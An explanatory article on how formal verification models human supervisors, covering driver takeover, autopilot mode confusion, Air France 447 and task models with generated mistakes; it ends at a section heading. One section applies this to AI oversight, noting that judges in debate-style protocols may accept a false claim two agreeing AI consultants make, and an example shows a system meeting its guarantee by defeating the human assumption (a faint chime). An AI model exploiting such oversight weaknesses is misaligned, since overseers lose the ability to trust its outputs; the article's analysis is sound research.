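# How formal verification models the human supervisor, from driver takeover to AI oversight

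## Supervisors, takeover and formal verification: the basic ideas

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for example that two trains can never enter the same stretch of track. It works best where engineers can write down exactly how each part behaves, as they can with computer hardware. It becomes harder when one of the parts is a person. A car that steers itself on the motorway, an airliner on autopilot and a drone on a programmed route all depend on a *supervisor*, a person who watches the automation and steps in when it goes wrong. A proof that such a system is safe needs a *supervisor model*, a mathematical description of what the supervisor may do, how fast and with what errors.

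### What the supervisor does

An airline pilot spends much of a flight choosing autopilot modes and watching what the autopilot does with them. A drone operator may let the aircraft fly itself while studying its camera images or choosing where it goes next. Both work under *shared autonomy*, in which a person and an automated system divide control of a task or pass it between them. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, an early survey of the field, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) explain that operators who used to control a system now monitor it, sometimes without training for that. They may fixate on one task and neglect the rest, or rely on the automation so heavily that they check its information less carefully.

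For cars there is an official vocabulary. SAE International, an engineers' association, and the standards body ISO set it out in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation, and the levels in the middle matter most here:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises it the whole time.
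- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person in the seat need not supervise but must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking.
- At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to respond.

PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a handout for the public, explains the difference between Levels 2 and 3 more plainly. You are driving when Level 2 features are on, even if your feet are off the pedals, but you are not driving when Level 3 features are on, even if you are sitting in the driver's seat.

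These levels define roles, not behaviour. Under the SAE definitions, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. "Level 3" therefore specifies what the person ought to do, but not how many people do it or how quickly, and a proof needs that information too.

### States, properties and proofs

A hypothetical Level 3 car drives itself until it reaches the limit of what it can handle. It then issues a *takeover request*, the signal that the driver must resume control (UN vehicle rules call it a transition demand). The car can keep driving itself for 8 more seconds, after which it needs a driver.

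To analyse the car, an engineer describes it as a set of *states* and *transitions*. A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. If time runs in whole seconds, eleven states are enough. In the first, the automation is driving and has made no takeover request. In the next eight, a request is 0 to 7 seconds old and the driver has not yet responded. In the tenth, the driver is in control, and in the eleventh, nobody is. From each waiting state, either the driver takes over or another second passes. If the eighth second passes without a takeover, the model moves to the state in which nobody is in control.

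The requirement on this car is a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, it takes one line:

$\mathrm{AG}\ \neg(\text{control} = \text{nobody})$

A stands for "on every possible run", G for "at every moment" and ¬ for "not", so the formula means that on every possible run, at every moment, it is not the case that nobody is in control. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) lists two other common kinds of property: that the system eventually reaches some desired state, and that every trigger eventually gets a response. The response property is too weak for a takeover request, because a driver who took over after an hour would satisfy it. Adding the 8-second clock turns it into a safety property, which fails if the driver has not taken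 over within 8 seconds.

*Model checking* automatically searches all states of a model to decide whether a property holds. If the search reaches a bad state, the program returns a counterexample, the step-by-step run that leads there. Large systems are hard to check because every variable an engineer adds can multiply the number of states. Efficient encodings help considerably. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions an analysis of Bluetooth whose models had more than ten billion states. Road testing needs no model but covers only the situations that come up. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident in its safety statistics.

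In *controller synthesis*, a program constructs a controller that satisfies a property the engineer supplies, instead of checking an existing controller. Hajnorouzi and colleagues treat this as a game between the automation on one side and the human and the environment on the other. A winning strategy for the automation keeps the system out of every unsafe state, whatever moves the human and the environment make within the model. Sometimes no winning strategy exists, and then either the automation needs more powers or the model of the human has to change.

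### Three drivers, three verdicts

Everything about the invented car is now fixed except the driver.

In the first model, the driver may do anything, so at each second they either take over or don't. This model is *nondeterministic*, meaning that it lists possible actions without probabilities, so a proof must cover all of them. After a request, the driver can take over at any second from 1 to 8, or never, which gives nine possible runs. Eight of these are fine, but the run without a takeover ends with nobody in control, so the property is false. It is false even if such drivers are rare, because the model doesn't include how likely each run is.

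Here "anything" includes only the actions that the model lists. The model does not list grabbing the wheel in alarm and swerving into the next lane, so no verification result for this model covers a driver who does that.

Assuming that the driver always responds within 6 seconds removes a transition from the model. Once the request is 5 seconds old, the only remaining transition puts the driver in control, so the model can no longer reach the state with nobody in control. The property holds with 2 seconds to spare, so the assumption is stronger than it needs to be, and "always within 8 seconds" would be enough. It helps to find the weakest assumption that still proves the property, because real people are more likely to satisfy it.

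Synthesis gives matching results. Suppose the car knows 20 seconds ahead that its stretch of motorway is ending and can choose when to issue the request. An easy winning strategy with the 6-second driver is to issue it at least 6 seconds before the end. If the driver may do anything, no timing guarantees a win.

The third driver responds in time with probability 0.97. That calls for a *Markov model*, in which the next state depends only on the present state, through probabilities or rates. The original property is false here too, because a bad run exists. A more useful property has a number in it. In the notation of *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), it looks like this:

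$P_{\geq 0.95}\,[\,F^{\leq 8}\ \text{driver in control}\,]$

The statement "the driver is in control within 8 seconds of the request with probability at least 0.95" is true, but it would be false if the bound were 0.99.

Even at 0.97 per request, the chance of at least one miss grows over a year of driving. If the requests are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them without a miss is $0.97^{10}$, or about 0.74, and for a hundred it is about 0.05. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since a drowsy driver who misses one request is more likely to miss the next. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes one way to relax it, in which the probability that the human overrides the automation changes from step to step and the system estimates it from observed behaviour.

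Engineers can also mix the two approaches by giving probabilities to some events and leaving others open. The result is a *Markov decision process*, and a model checker can compute the worst case over all the open choices.

### If H, then P

Each of these verdicts is about the car together with a supervisor model, H. It states either that property P holds if the supervisor behaves like H, or that P fails for that H. A result of the first kind is a *conditional guarantee*. Every proof about a system with a supervisor has this form, even when the driver may do anything, because H still limits the driver to the listed actions.

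Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write the general form as "assumptions imply guarantees" and set out its four cases. The implication fails in only one, when the assumptions hold but the guarantees do not. When the assumptions are false, the implication is true whatever the system does. So if a real driver needs 9 seconds, the theorem about the 6-second driver is still correct, but it guarantees nothing about how the system behaves with the slower driver.

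In synthesis, a system can satisfy the implication by making H false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win the match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Suppose a synthesised car may choose between a loud chime and a faint one, and H is the assumption that the driver responds to every request within 6 seconds. The car can then satisfy the implication by using the faint chime, so that the driver fails to respond in time. The formula allows this, although no engineer would build such a car on purpose.

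Bloem and colleagues recommend scepticism about assumptions about any component whose role a human operator fills. They also want systems to meet their guarantees as well as possible when the assumptions fail. For the car, the obvious way to do this is a *fallback manoeuvre*, which the system performs by itself if the person does not take over.

### Adding a fallback manoeuvre

The model can have the car brake to a stop in its lane when the eighth second runs out. Only one transition changes, so that the last waiting state leads to "the car is stopping" instead of "nobody is in control". The SAE definitions include a similar function for Level 3 vehicles, a controlled stop in the vehicle's path after the user has failed to respond for too long.

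| Driver | Driver in control within 8 s | Driver in control or car stopping, if the fallback always works | The same, if the fallback works with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May do anything | False | True | Probability at least 0.99 |
| Always responds within 6 s | True | True, and the car never uses the fallback | Probability 1 |
| Responds in time with probability 0.97 | Probability 0.97 | True | Probability 0.9997 |

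The first column is the same as before because braking does not make drivers take over faster. The improvement comes from checking a weaker property, which counts stopping the car as a good outcome. Whether stopping is good depends on the road. A car standing still in a motorway lane may be in considerable danger, and "True" in the second column does not rule that out.

In the last column, people are in danger only if both the third driver and the fallback fail, which has probability 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Multiplying assumes the two failures are independent. A burst tyre could startle the driver and impair the braking at once, and a shared cause like this would make the true probability higher. The driver who may do anything might never respond, so in the worst case the guarantee depends entirely on the brakes.

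That entry also distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4, where safety should not depend on H. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves, but only when there is a clear hard shoulder, so in other cases their safety still depends on H.

### Checking H against people

A model checker can settle whether P follows from H, but finding out whether drivers behave like H requires observing people. Bolton and colleagues treat this as a problem of model validity, noting that verification with an invalid model may report problems that the real system does not have or miss ones that it does.

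Wang and Pinto explain that the supervisor model is usually the weak part because engineers can model the machine they design, but a model of the human has to account for psychology, behaviour and social setting, which are hard to formalise. Their survey's table of formal models of human operators has twelve entries, some covering several works. Five entries deal with timing and only one with probability. In the example of the 8-second car, modelling any of the drivers requires timing, and modelling the third also requires probability.

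The assumptions about the drivers also differ in how an experiment could test them. One slow driver is enough to refute "always within 6 seconds", which no number of prompt responses can prove. Small studies can easily miss the slow drivers. If drivers are too late 3 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of ten-trial studies will record no late response (the same $0.97^{10}$ as before) and so fail to refute the false assumption. Testing the claim of 0.97 takes more trials. If 97 of 100 drivers respond in time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.91 to 0.99, so the study would not establish even a rate of 0.95. Experimenters have measured real takeover times, and the rules for automated lane keeping draw on such figures.

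Proof and experiment can complement each other. Bolton and colleagues suggest using verification to find the rare conditions in which a person and a machine might fail together, then testing people in those conditions. They also report that some researchers run formal models as interactive programs and compare the modelled behaviour with that of real users. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose an intermediate check, running the synthesised controller against a detailed cognitive simulation of the driver. This can expose errors in the simplified driver model used for synthesis, but it only compares one model with another, so the simulation still needs to be tested against people.

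### From takeover to scalable oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar on human oversight, treats oversight as a safety layer around an AI system. It includes handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In much supervision of AI, however, the supervisor reads a program, an argument or a research result and decides whether to accept it, with no controls to take over. The *judge* is the person who decides, or a model standing in for that person. A judge can err by *false acceptance*, accepting a false claim, or by *false rejection*, rejecting a true one.

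*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote its two standard definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews several of the methods, including splitting a hard evaluation into easier ones, supervising each step of a model's reasoning, and debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol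 in production.

Claims about these methods also depend on a human model H, which some papers state explicitly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants advise a judge, who adopts their answer with probability close to 1 whenever they agree. This is the same sort of assumption as the 0.97 driver, and it means that if both consultants agree on something false, the judge will almost always accept it. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on two error rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Other assumptions are harder to quantify. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree about some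 of them.

The choice of judge in an experiment also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges and the AI models that often replace them differ in this way, so a result obtained with an AI judge may not hold for people. As with the driver in the car, the question for each method is which assumptions about the judge its claims rest on and whether an experiment could refute them.

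## Autopilot altitude capture: the pilot's understanding as a state machine

The drivers of the Level 3 car differed only in how promptly they responded. A supervisor can also respond promptly but do the wrong thing because they misunderstand what the machine is doing. The standard examples are aircraft autopilots. An autopilot has many *modes*, settings that change how it behaves, and *mode confusion* occurs when the pilot is wrong about which mode it is in. The pilot predicts the autopilot's behaviour from a *mental model*, an internal picture of how it works. An *automation surprise* occurs when the autopilot behaves differently from what the pilot predicted.

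### A climb to 5,000 feet

In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour flights in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed one of the five altitude errors from the study.

The autopilot's *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs. VERT SPD holds a fixed vertical speed, IAS varies the climb rate to hold a fixed airspeed, and ALT HLD holds the present altitude. The pilot can separately arm *altitude capture*, which makes the aircraft level off at an altitude set on a dial. If capture is not armed, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely. When the aircraft nears the set altitude with capture armed, the autopilot automatically enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off. Entering ALT CAP disarms capture.

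The crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set the dial to 5,000, which armed capture, and climbed at about 2,000 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet he selected IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, and one small display window went from "ALT" to blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot into VERT SPD with capture disarmed, so it would no longer level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

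Capture had in fact armed. The captain's remark suggests he believed that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, so an overshoot could only mean that capture had never armed.

### Two machines, one set of events

Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's mental model is a second machine with one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the chosen altitude. Both machines receive the same events.

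| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD | Changes pitch mode | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if armed | Expectation switches on or off |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | If capture is armed, enters ALT CAP and disarms capture | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | If in ALT CAP or armed, enters ALT HLD with capture disarmed | Expectation switches off |

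The two machines agree when this condition holds:

$\text{pilot expects capture} \iff (\text{capture armed} \lor \text{pitch mode} = \text{ALT CAP})$

A program called Murφ, from Stanford University, then tried the events in every possible order and checked the condition after each one. In 0.24 seconds it found a sequence that breaks it:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects capture | Agree? |
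|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes | No |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. In the third row the machines still agree, because ALT CAP will level the aircraft off. Not knowing about ALT CAP causes the pilot no problem until they use the vertical speed wheel.

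The model contains no altitudes, speeds or times, so the aircraft can "reach" the altitude before getting near it. Rushby left the model loose on purpose, because if it never breaks the condition, a more realistic one with fewer possible sequences won't either. But a counterexample may be physically impossible, so somebody has to check each one. Rushby also says he has no idea whether his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot.

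### Repairing the autopilot

Leveson and Palmer, who had examined the same case by hand, proposed that capture should stay armed until the autopilot enters ALT HLD. When Rushby made this change in the model, the original counterexample disappeared but a new one appeared. If the pilot arms capture and then selects ALT HLD during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarms capture while the pilot still expects capture to occur.

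Rushby responded by letting ALT HLD suspend capture instead of cancelling it. Murφ then found another error, in which the pilot presses the capture button a second time to cancel capture, but the autopilot has already entered ALT CAP. Capture disarms, but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, and the search finished without an error. It covered only seven states: the three ordinary pitch modes, each with capture armed or disarmed, and ALT CAP with capture armed.

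The last repair switches off the rule for the button during ALT CAP. Rushby's program uses that single rule for both machines, so the repair changes the pilot's model (H in the conditional guarantee) as well as the autopilot. The "no error" result therefore applies to a pilot who knows that the button does nothing in that mode, although the original mental model did not include ALT CAP. A pilot who pressed the button during ALT CAP and believed that capture was off would again be wrong about the autopilot's state. An airline would have to train its pilots to match the changed model.

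Checking only whether the pilot's expectation is correct can also miss other problems. For example, Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might make the autopilot switch rapidly between pitch modes near the chosen altitude, which this check would not reveal.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. Murφ then found numerous errors. They disappeared when he added a light that shows whether capture is armed, had the pilot check it before every action, and required the pilot's expectation to match the autopilot's state only after the pilot's own actions.

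### Defining mode confusion

Rushby wrote his agreement condition for one autopilot. Degani and Heymann, in work published in 2002, gave a more general test. They describe the machine and the user's model separately, combine them into one machine whose states are pairs, and search for three kinds of bad pair. The altitude case has an example of each:

- In an *error* state, the user's model and the machine are in different modes. The last row of the counterexample is one.
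- In a *blocking* state, the machine can make a mode change that the user's model lacks. This is already true one row earlier, when selecting VERT SPD would cancel the capture.
- In an *augmenting* state, the user's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make. A pilot who tries to cancel capture during ALT CAP in the fully repaired design is in this position.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, define mode confusion through *refinement*, the relation between a specification and a correct implementation of it. The mental model plays the part of the specification. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can perform, and a *failure* is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process may refuse after s. A process P refines a process S if

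$\mathrm{traces}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{traces}(S) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{failures}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{failures}(S)$

Mode confusion exists when the machine's safety-relevant behaviour, as the user perceives it, does not refine the user's mental model of that behaviour. This means the machine either does something the user has ruled out or fails to do something the user is counting on.

Suppose the captain does not notice the display window go blank, so the switch to ALT CAP is invisible to him. In his mental model, the aircraft must level off at 5,000 feet after "arm capture, select VERT SPD". The real autopilot may refuse to level off if he selected VERT SPD during ALT CAP. The pair (⟨arm, select VERT SPD⟩, {level off}) is therefore a failure of the autopilot but not of the mental model, and refinement does not hold. Comparing traces alone could miss this, because an autopilot that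 never levels off performs no event that the captain ruled out.

Other authors generally require the two models to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the machine refine the pilot's mental model, so a pilot who knows that the aircraft may or may not level off is not confused when it doesn't. That seems right for a pilot with one or two such doubts, but it also means that a pilot who expects anything at all never counts as confused, since every machine refines a model that permits everything. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that a mental model with many open possibilities can overload the user, but they count the resulting mistakes as errors in using the model. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, use a stricter relation called full control, in which the user must know exactly which commands are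 available but may allow for more responses than the machine produces.

### What the pilots of Air France 447 believed

In the altitude case, the pilot's belief is a single yes or no. Researchers have tried richer descriptions of a pilot's beliefs for the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice probably clogged a Pitot probe, which measures airspeed. The airspeed readings then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from Normal Law, which protects against stalling, to Alternate Law 2, which lacks some of those protections. The pilot pulled the nose up hard, the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift, and the stall alarm rang more than 75 times.

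Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, infers what the pilot did not know from what the pilot did. Ahrenbach uses *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, in which a pilot knows p if p is true in every situation the pilot considers possible, and adds an axiom that pilots perform an action only if they believe it is safe.

Let p be "the stall protections are on". The pilot pulled up hard, so he believed that this was safe, and so he believed p. But p was false and nobody can know a falsehood, so he did not know p. In this logic, anyone who believes p also believes that they know p. Since his beliefs were consistent, he cannot have known that he was ignorant:

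$\neg K p \;\land\; \neg K \neg K p$

Ahrenbach checked a formal version of the case in the proof assistant Coq. A flight computer could in principle draw the same inference from the pilot's inputs and try to alert him. The weak point is the axiom about safe actions, which excludes a pilot who pulls back in panic or from habit. Ahrenbach also goes too far in calling a mistaken belief in Normal Law the only explanation for the pilot's inputs.

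Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, in *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, find several explanations for why the pilot pulled the stick. Their model gives the pilots a few rules: buffeting or a stall alarm means a stall, a sudden acceleration means overspeed, and the two cannot occur together. The correct response is to push the stick in a stall and pull it in overspeed. At the first step, all three signs were present and the pilot pulled. A program then looks for the smallest sets of observations or rules that he could have ignored for his action to make sense. If he ignored the buffeting and the alarm, the remaining sign indicated overspeed, and pulling was correct. At the next step, both stall signs stopped, the aircraft was losing height, and the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots what manoeuvre to make, indicated another pull, all of which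 supported the mistaken belief that the aircraft was in overspeed.

A poster from LMF, the formal methods laboratory at Paris-Saclay, reports 900,000 possible explanations in the tree of belief states for this flight. The researchers rank them by whether they fit known cognitive biases, such as preferring evidence that confirms what one already thinks. The ranking may help investigators choose which hypotheses to pursue, but it can't establish what the crew believed. Wang and Pinto describe another analysis, which uses degrees of belief and reproduces a finding that the pilots, just before the crash, believed none of the signals on their displays. The analyses cover different moments of the flight, which explains some of the disagreement, but the same accident is still compatible with quite different formal accounts of the pilots' minds.

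Standard epistemic logic also has the problem of *logical omniscience*. It defines knowledge as truth in every situation the pilot considers possible, so a pilot who knows p and knows that p implies q automatically knows q. A pilot who knows the flight manual and the instrument readings therefore knows everything that follows from them. The logic rules out a pilot who hears the stall alarm, knows what it means and still doesn't know that the aircraft is stalling, yet something very close to that seems to have happened on flight 447. Ahrenbach weakens some of the usual assumptions about knowledge but keeps the definition that causes this problem.

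One solution is to count as knowledge only what the pilot has worked out. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) uses a limited inference procedure to generate a pilot's knowledge step by step. On final approach, the procedure first concludes that the aircraft is not configured for landing, and then that the pilot should abandon the landing and climb away. Someone still has to decide how much inference a pilot can manage in the time available, which can't be determined by logic.

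### Where the mental model comes from

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) argues that an analyst can build a generic mental model from the displays, the operator's manual and the expectation that the system behaves fairly regularly, without having to extract a particular pilot's model. In his view, most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could match them. He and his colleagues used generic models to reproduce reported surprises in the autopilots of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. This is decent evidence that the method finds real flaws, but weaker evidence that it predicts new surprises, because these were already known.

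A training manual describes what pilots learn at the start. Rushby draws on work by Denis Javaux, who proposed that experience then simplifies a mental model as people forget rules they rarely use and merge similar ones. Rushby suggests checking a new design first against the model from the manual and then against a simplified version. Training records could show which pilots had learned the manual's model, but by this theory they would become a poorer guide to the pilots' current mental models as the pilots gained experience.

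Bredereke and Lankenau note that interviews and questionnaires have their own problems, since users learn and forget, and may say one thing while acting on another. They tried the interview method on an automated wheelchair, with Lankenau himself as the user. Although he had driven it extensively and had seen its source code, the check showed that he wrongly believed the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped, a simplification of the kind Javaux describes. After they corrected this belief and dealt with the other problems, a search of about 100,000 states found no more mode confusion. They add that the proof holds only for this user and while his mental model stays the same.

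A proof of "no mode confusion" applies only to pilots who have the mental model it assumes. A counterexample, however, is worth acting on if even a few pilots have that model, and the captain's "it didn't arm" suggests that at least one did. The check is also easy to repeat with a different mental model. Rushby proposes checking an A320 pilot's mental model against the larger A340 to see what conversion training should cover. None of his MD-88 searches took more than a quarter of a second, so finding out what pilots believe is likely to be much more work than checking the consequences of those beliefs.

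## Cruise control: the driver's task as a model, with mistakes added

Rushby's search let the pilot use any control at any moment, so it could return a sequence that no crew would have a reason to perform. Engineers who design procedures and displays usually know what the operator is trying to achieve and the steps for achieving it, and they write these down in a *task-analytic model*. In *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011) made such models searchable by a model checker. They write the models in a language called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) and demonstrate it on a driver with cruise control.

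### Activities, actions and conditions

An EOFM task is a tree with a goal at the top, such as driving at the desired speed. The goal divides into *activities*, such as accelerating or maintaining speed, and these end in *actions*, such as pressing the accelerator, which the model does not break down further. Each branching point has a rule for how many of the parts the person performs and in what order, such as all of them in sequence, exactly one, or several at the same moment. To maintain speed, the driver either keeps the pedal where it is or switches on cruise control and releases the pedal at the same moment.

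An activity can have three conditions. For accelerating, they are:

- *Precondition* (when it can start): the car is below the desired speed.
- *Repeat condition* (when it can run again): the car is still below the desired speed.
- *Completion condition* (when it is finished): the car has reached the desired speed, or the driver has to deal with merging traffic or a traffic light.

Each activity is Ready, Executing or Done. It goes from Ready to Executing when its turn comes in the tree, its precondition is true and its completion condition is false. If the completion condition is already true, it goes straight to Done. Once its parts have finished, it either repeats or moves to Done, depending on its repeat and completion conditions. For example, a driver who is going slowly and wants to go fast presses the accelerator, finds that the car has reached only moderate speed, presses again, and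 stops accelerating once the car is going fast.

A Java program translates the tree into the language of SAL, a set of model checkers. Every activity and action becomes a variable with three possible values, and every rule for changing state becomes a transition. The driver model then alternates with the rest of the system. The driver acts, the car responds, the traffic light advances and the car moves up the road.

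The number of states depends heavily on whether the order of the actions is fixed. In a test with one activity and 24 actions, a fixed order gave 102 states. When the person had to perform all 24 but could do so in any order and overlap them, there were about 565 billion, which SAL still checked in 21 seconds because it encodes states compactly. *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses* (Bolton, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) later removed most of the activity variables, because the program can usually work out an activity's state from the states of its actions. The resulting models were much smaller and faster to check, but they still grew exponentially with the number of tasks.

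### Running a red light by the book

In the cruise-control example, a car approaches a traffic light through seven positions, from "very very far" to "at intersection". The car is either stopped or moving at a slow, moderate or fast speed. Halfway along, another car may try to merge from a ramp. The driver has three tasks: driving at the desired speed, avoiding merging traffic and responding to the light.

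The safety property is that the car never reaches the intersection moving while the light is red:

$\mathrm{G}\ \neg(\text{position} = \text{intersection} \land \text{speed} \neq \text{stopped} \land \text{light} = \text{red})$

SAL found a run that violates it:

| Position | Speed | Light | What the driver does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very very far | Slow | Green | Presses the accelerator to reach moderate speed |
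| Very far | Moderate | Green | Switches on cruise control and releases the pedal |
| Far | Moderate | Green | Nothing |
| Merging | Moderate | Green | Presses the accelerator so that the other car can merge behind |
| Close | Fast | Yellow | Releases the pedal to roll to a stop |
| Very close | Moderate | Red | Nothing, because the car seems to be rolling to a stop |
| At intersection | Moderate | Red | |

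(The published description gives the speed at "very close" as slow, but by the model's own rules cruise control holds the car at moderate.)

Without cruise control, the plan would have worked. A car with the pedal released loses two speed levels per step, so it would have gone from fast to slow and then stopped. With cruise control on, the car slowed only to the cruising speed. The driver's procedure is to brake near a red light unless the car has just decelerated. Because the car had just decelerated, the procedure did not call for braking.

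Every action the driver took followed the task model, so in that sense the driver made no mistake. But the modeled driver does not remember switching on cruise control and has to infer its state from the pedal and the car's deceleration. Bolton and colleagues note that they could have added a variable for this memory, but then the model checker would not have found the problem. The hazard would still affect drivers who forget. The modeled driver is also too capable in one respect, because EOFM assumes that people perceive all the information available to them.

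The suggested repair is a dashboard light that shows whether cruise control is on. The driver's procedure also changes to include checking the light before choosing how to slow down. With both changes, the property holds. As with Rushby's autopilot, the repair changes the supervisor model as well as the machine, and the proof does not cover a driver who ignores the light.

The example is very coarse. A real driver crossing the last stretch of road would have several chances to notice that the car was not stopping, but the modeled driver makes only one decision. Bolton and colleagues' driver model is 168 lines of EOFM, which translate into 439 lines of SAL. They give no state count or running time for it, but they report both for a more dangerous machine that they used to study mistakes.

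### Generating mistakes

An engineer could add mistakes to a task model by hand, but would tend to add only the ones that come to mind. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, add them automatically. They use a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who sorted mistakes by what an observer would see and not by their causes. The program replaces every action in the task with a small tree that offers these options:

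- perform the correct action
- leave it out
- perform it and then repeat it
- perform any other available action, before the correct one, after it or in its place.

A counter tracks the mistakes, and no further mistakes are possible once it reaches a limit, k. Without a limit, the person could do almost anything and the task model would serve no purpose. Hollnagel's list also includes starting or finishing an action too early or too late, but the method does not represent time, so it leaves these out.

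The test case is a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. It has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an x-ray mode for deeper tissue. The x-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current, and the dose can be lethal unless a spreader is in front of the beam. The safety property is that the beam never fires at x-ray power with the spreader out of place. The model checker verified this property for a technician who makes no mistakes, searching 1,648 states in 0.90 seconds. When the technician could make up to one mistake, it found a violation in 44 seconds.

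Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, describes the failure that an earlier version of the program found:

1. The patient needs electron treatment, but the technician presses X instead of E. The machine moves the spreader into place and selects x-ray power.
2. The technician sees the x-ray data on the screen and goes back.
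3. The technician presses E. The spreader moves out at once, but the power takes longer to change.
4. The technician confirms the data, waits until the machine indicates that the beam is ready, and fires. The power is still at the x-ray level.

The technician's only mistake was the first keystroke. The technician noticed it, but properly correcting it created the danger. Bolton's repair prevents the machine from indicating that the beam is ready until the power is right. The property then held with up to one mistake, after a search of 45,290 states in 42 seconds.

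### What "at most k mistakes" means

The result for the repaired machine is a conditional guarantee, which assumes that H is a technician who follows the procedure with at most one mistake of the listed kinds. The guarantee holds wherever that mistake occurs, so nobody has to guess which step is likely to go wrong, but it does not cover two mistakes, even if both are minor.

The counter also counts each wrong action separately, even when several come from the same misunderstanding. Suppose the technician misreads the prescription and believes that the patient needs x-rays. Pressing X is one mistake, and confirming the x-ray data is another, because the procedure calls for going back. A proof for k = 1 therefore does not cover a technician who is wrong about one thing and acts consistently on it. Assuming at most one mistake per run is plausible if a run is a single treatment, but not if it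 covers a year of treatments.

An analyst can rule out a particular mistake and check the model again. When Bolton ruled out pressing X instead of E, the unrepaired machine satisfied the property, so every dangerous run with at most one mistake involved that error. This is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to leave the machine unrepaired and tell technicians to be careful.

Raising k can make the model much larger. In one of Bolton's tests, with a single-step task and four available actions, the model had 10 states with no mistakes allowed, 174 with one and 74,850 with four. Letting the operator do anything at all sometimes produces a smaller model. For the radiation machine, such a model had only 4,400 states, because it did not have to keep track of the task. But an unconstrained operator can make many properties false for uninteresting reasons. Bolton and colleagues observe that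 a pilot can always crash the aircraft, and similarly, a technician who may press anything can always give the wrong treatment. Limiting the number of mistakes lets analysts check how many it takes to make a property false.

### Putting probabilities on mistakes

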